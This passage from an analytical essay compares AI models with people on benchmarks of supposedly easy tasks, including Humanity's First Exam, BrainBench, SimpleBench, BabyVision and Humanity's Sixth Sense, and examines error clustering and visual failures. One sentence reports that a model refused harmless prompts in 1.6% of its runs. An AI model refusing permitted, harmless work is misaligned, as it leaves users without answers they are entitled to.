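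If its errors were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra would score $0.978^{16}$, or about 70%. It actually scored 92.4% because its errors are concentrated on a few prompts. The model is very consistent across attempts. Its pass@4 is hardly higher than its pass^4, so extra attempts rarely help. The published figures imply that it missed about 11 prompts in all six runs, and that these prompts account for about 66 of its 73 wrong answers.

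Kelly and colleagues conclude that lack of ability rarely explains leading models' failures, since the top 12 solve at least 99% of families at least once. But a family counts as solved at least once if any of 16 runs on four different prompts is right. A model that always solved three of the prompts and never solved the fourth would score 100% on that measure and 0% on family pass^4, even though its result on each prompt never changed. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model missed in all six runs, and the other half from prompts that it got right only some of the time.

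The way errors are spread within families supports their conclusion better. If a model lacked a skill, it should fail several prompts that need that skill. But Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 was 80.5%, only slightly above the 77.4% expected if errors on the four prompts were unrelated. Whether a model fails seems to depend more on the details of the prompt than on the type of task.

Different models often fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models made errors on the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed runs. That variant may mislead models, or it may be faulty despite passing the audit. The four people answered only the seeds, so the 408 variants have no human scores. Seeds and variants were about equally hard for the leading models, which suggests that few variants are faulty. But each faulty prompt can lower family pass^4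 by up to 1/136, or 0.7 points, so about ten would be enough to explain GPT-6.2 Astra's entire shortfall.

Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because the prompts are harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its runs, which lowered its family pass^4 from 67.4% to 63.0%.

### How people would compare

Individual people were 90.8% accurate on the final seeds, which is below the pass@1 of the 12 best models, although the models' figures also include the variants. Kelly and colleagues attribute all 50 wrong answers on these seeds to human error rather than to the questions. On one of the original seeds, which asked for the capital letters in a sentence, three of four people left out or added a letter.

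Nobody answered a family 16 times, so family pass^4 has no human counterpart. If people's errors were independent, 90.8% accuracy would give them a family pass^4 of only 21%. Their actual score could be higher if they kept making mistakes on the same few tasks, as the models do, or if they improved with practice. The closest available figure is the 63% of seeds (86 of 136) that all four people solved. Sixteen of the 18 models have a higher pass^4, but this compares four people who each tried once with one model that tried repeatedly. Models fail some easy tasks on the exam, but the results don't establish that people are more reliable overall.

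People and models also find different tasks hard. On the 315 original seeds, people were least accurate on mathematical and symbolic tasks (76%) and most accurate on visual ones (84%). The 18 models, tested on a different set of seeds, averaged 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks and 83% on visual ones. Because the seeds differ, the order of the categories can be compared but not the percentages. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models nearly always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for models.

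The researchers kept only prompts that caused errors, so the failure rates don't describe ordinary use. This selection matters less for comparing the newest models, since 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers collected the prompts. It may have lowered the scores of older models used for selection, such as GPT-5.5, which has a pass@1 of 84.5%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't used for selection, scored only 87.2%, so most of the rise to 97.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra probably reflects better models.

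### Images and extra reasoning

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the models' wrong answers by cause. It classified 73% as errors of visual perception, including 31% where a model misjudged a position, direction or path and 23% where it miscounted objects. A second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. Since 58% of the prompts include an image, the figures imply that a prompt with an image produced about twice as many wrong answers as one without.

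The 73% mostly reflects weaker models. The two lowest-scoring models produced a third of all the wrong answers, while GPT-6.2 Astra produced about 1%. GPT-6.2 Astra still did worse on visual families (90.2%) than on mathematical and symbolic ones (98.3%), but the difference was much smaller than for most other models.

More reasoning before the answer generally helped much less with pictures. The table shows family pass^4 at the lowest and highest effort settings tested for each model.

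| Model | Mathematical and symbolic, low effort | Mathematical and symbolic, high effort | Visual, low effort | Visual, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57.2% | 96.0% | 84.3% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% | 97.5% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9% | 85.3% | 35.9% | 55.7% |

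One likely reason is that a model can write out a word letter by letter and check each step, but if it has misread a picture, further reasoning starts from the same misreading. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 20 points on visual tasks, however, so this isn't true of every model.

Some errors were unrelated to pictures. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the standard answer to a well-known puzzle even though the prompt had changed a key detail. Smaller models also made mistakes in simple text procedures. In 42 of 132 such cases, the model worked out the right result but then wrote a different answer.

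### BrainBench and the missing human score

*BrainBench* (Tang, March 2026) also tested models repeatedly on questions meant to be trivial for people. Its 100 questions cover 20 kinds of mistake. Several resemble the car wash question, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did best, answering correctly 80.3% of the time and getting 74.0% of the questions right on every run.

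The paper reports ten runs per question, but its results count 300 answers per model on 100 questions, which implies three. The discrepancy matters because answering correctly three times is much easier than ten times. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 241 right answers, an accuracy of 80.3%. If there were three runs and its errors were independent, it would have got only 52% of the questions right every time. It got 74 right every time, so the errors again cluster. Those 74 questions account for 222 of its right answers. The other 19 were spread over the remaining 26 questions, so it must have missed between 7 and 16 questions every time.

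Without human scores, we can't tell how many of these questions are really trivial. In one, the internet connection is down and the choice is between googling the troubleshooting steps and calling the provider. The expected answer is to call, but someone with a mobile phone could still google. In another, the choice is between walking and sailing to a dock 100 metres away to get a boat repaired. The boat has to be at the dock, but it may be in no condition to sail. Three of the questions never got a correct answer from any model, and human answers would help to show whether they are hard or faulty.

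Extended reasoning raised accuracy by about 3 points for both models that Tang tested with and without it. Tang also reports that it lowered accuracy in some categories, including a 20-point drop for Claude Opus 4.6 on questions about the scope of a word. But each category has five questions, each run three times, so a 20-point drop is only three of 15 answers.

SimpleBench, another text test of everyday reasoning, shows why human scores matter. Nine people averaged 83.7% on its more than 200 multiple-choice questions, though one might expect near-perfect scores on questions meant to need only everyday knowledge. Claude Fable scored 81.9%, and the test's makers have struck out their statement that people outperform every model tested. The 1.8-point difference means little because the human average comes from only nine people.

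### Two visual tests with human scores

In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 questions about pictures that require little language or knowledge, such as following a tangled line or finding a matching shadow. They based the question types on children's textbooks and tests of visual development, and two experts had to agree on each answer. Adults scored 94.1%. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7% over three runs. It also did worse than six-year-olds in a smaller pilot study.

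When asked which points were connected by lines, people scored 89.5%, GPT-5.2 31.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 13.2%. A person would probably trace the line with a finger, while these models had to answer in words. Chen and colleagues therefore made a second version in which image and video generators draw the solution on the picture. The generators showed promise at following lines but were still unreliable. The tested models are now about a year old, and newer ones may do much better.

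*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October 2026. Its 522 questions are about things that photographs and videos imply but don't show directly. One asks whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, and another asks why a person stops chasing a bus. Models answer in their own words, and another model checks whether each answer meets every listed requirement.

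| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| 20 people | 93.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 55.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra without the pictures | 6.6% |

Gemini 4 Argon's score comes from the leaderboard of Scale Labs, whose parent company helped create the test. The score is 1.8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, a difference smaller than each model's margin of error of about 4 points.

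The paper doesn't say that questions were chosen because models got them wrong, so selection is a less likely explanation for the low scores than in Humanity's First Exam. Selection does raise the human score, because three reviewers in turn had to approve every question and answer, and only 15% of the 3,466 original questions were kept. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a right answer to a question about feelings or intentions is one that agrees with the annotators, and may not be true of the people shown. This can't explain the whole gap between models and people, since GPT-6 Astra also trailed people on physical and spatial questions, scoring 53.6% to their 94.9%.

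GPT-6 Astra does far better on other tests of easy tasks, with a pass@1 of 96.8% on Humanity's First Exam. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without training. Its results on Humanity's Sixth Sense therefore don't show that it is generally unable to do what people find easy.

Some of the failures come from how models examine a picture. When Guo and colleagues let Claude Opus 5 use software tools to inspect the images and videos more closely, its score on 388 of the questions rose from 30.8% to 51.3%. GPT-6 Astra had the best result in that experiment, 59.3% with tools. Across the four combinations of model and tools, errors from missed visual clues fell from 154 to 110. Zooming in doesn't show how far away an object is, and errors where a model mistook objects that overlap in the picture for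 objects that line up in space hardly changed, from 102 to 101.
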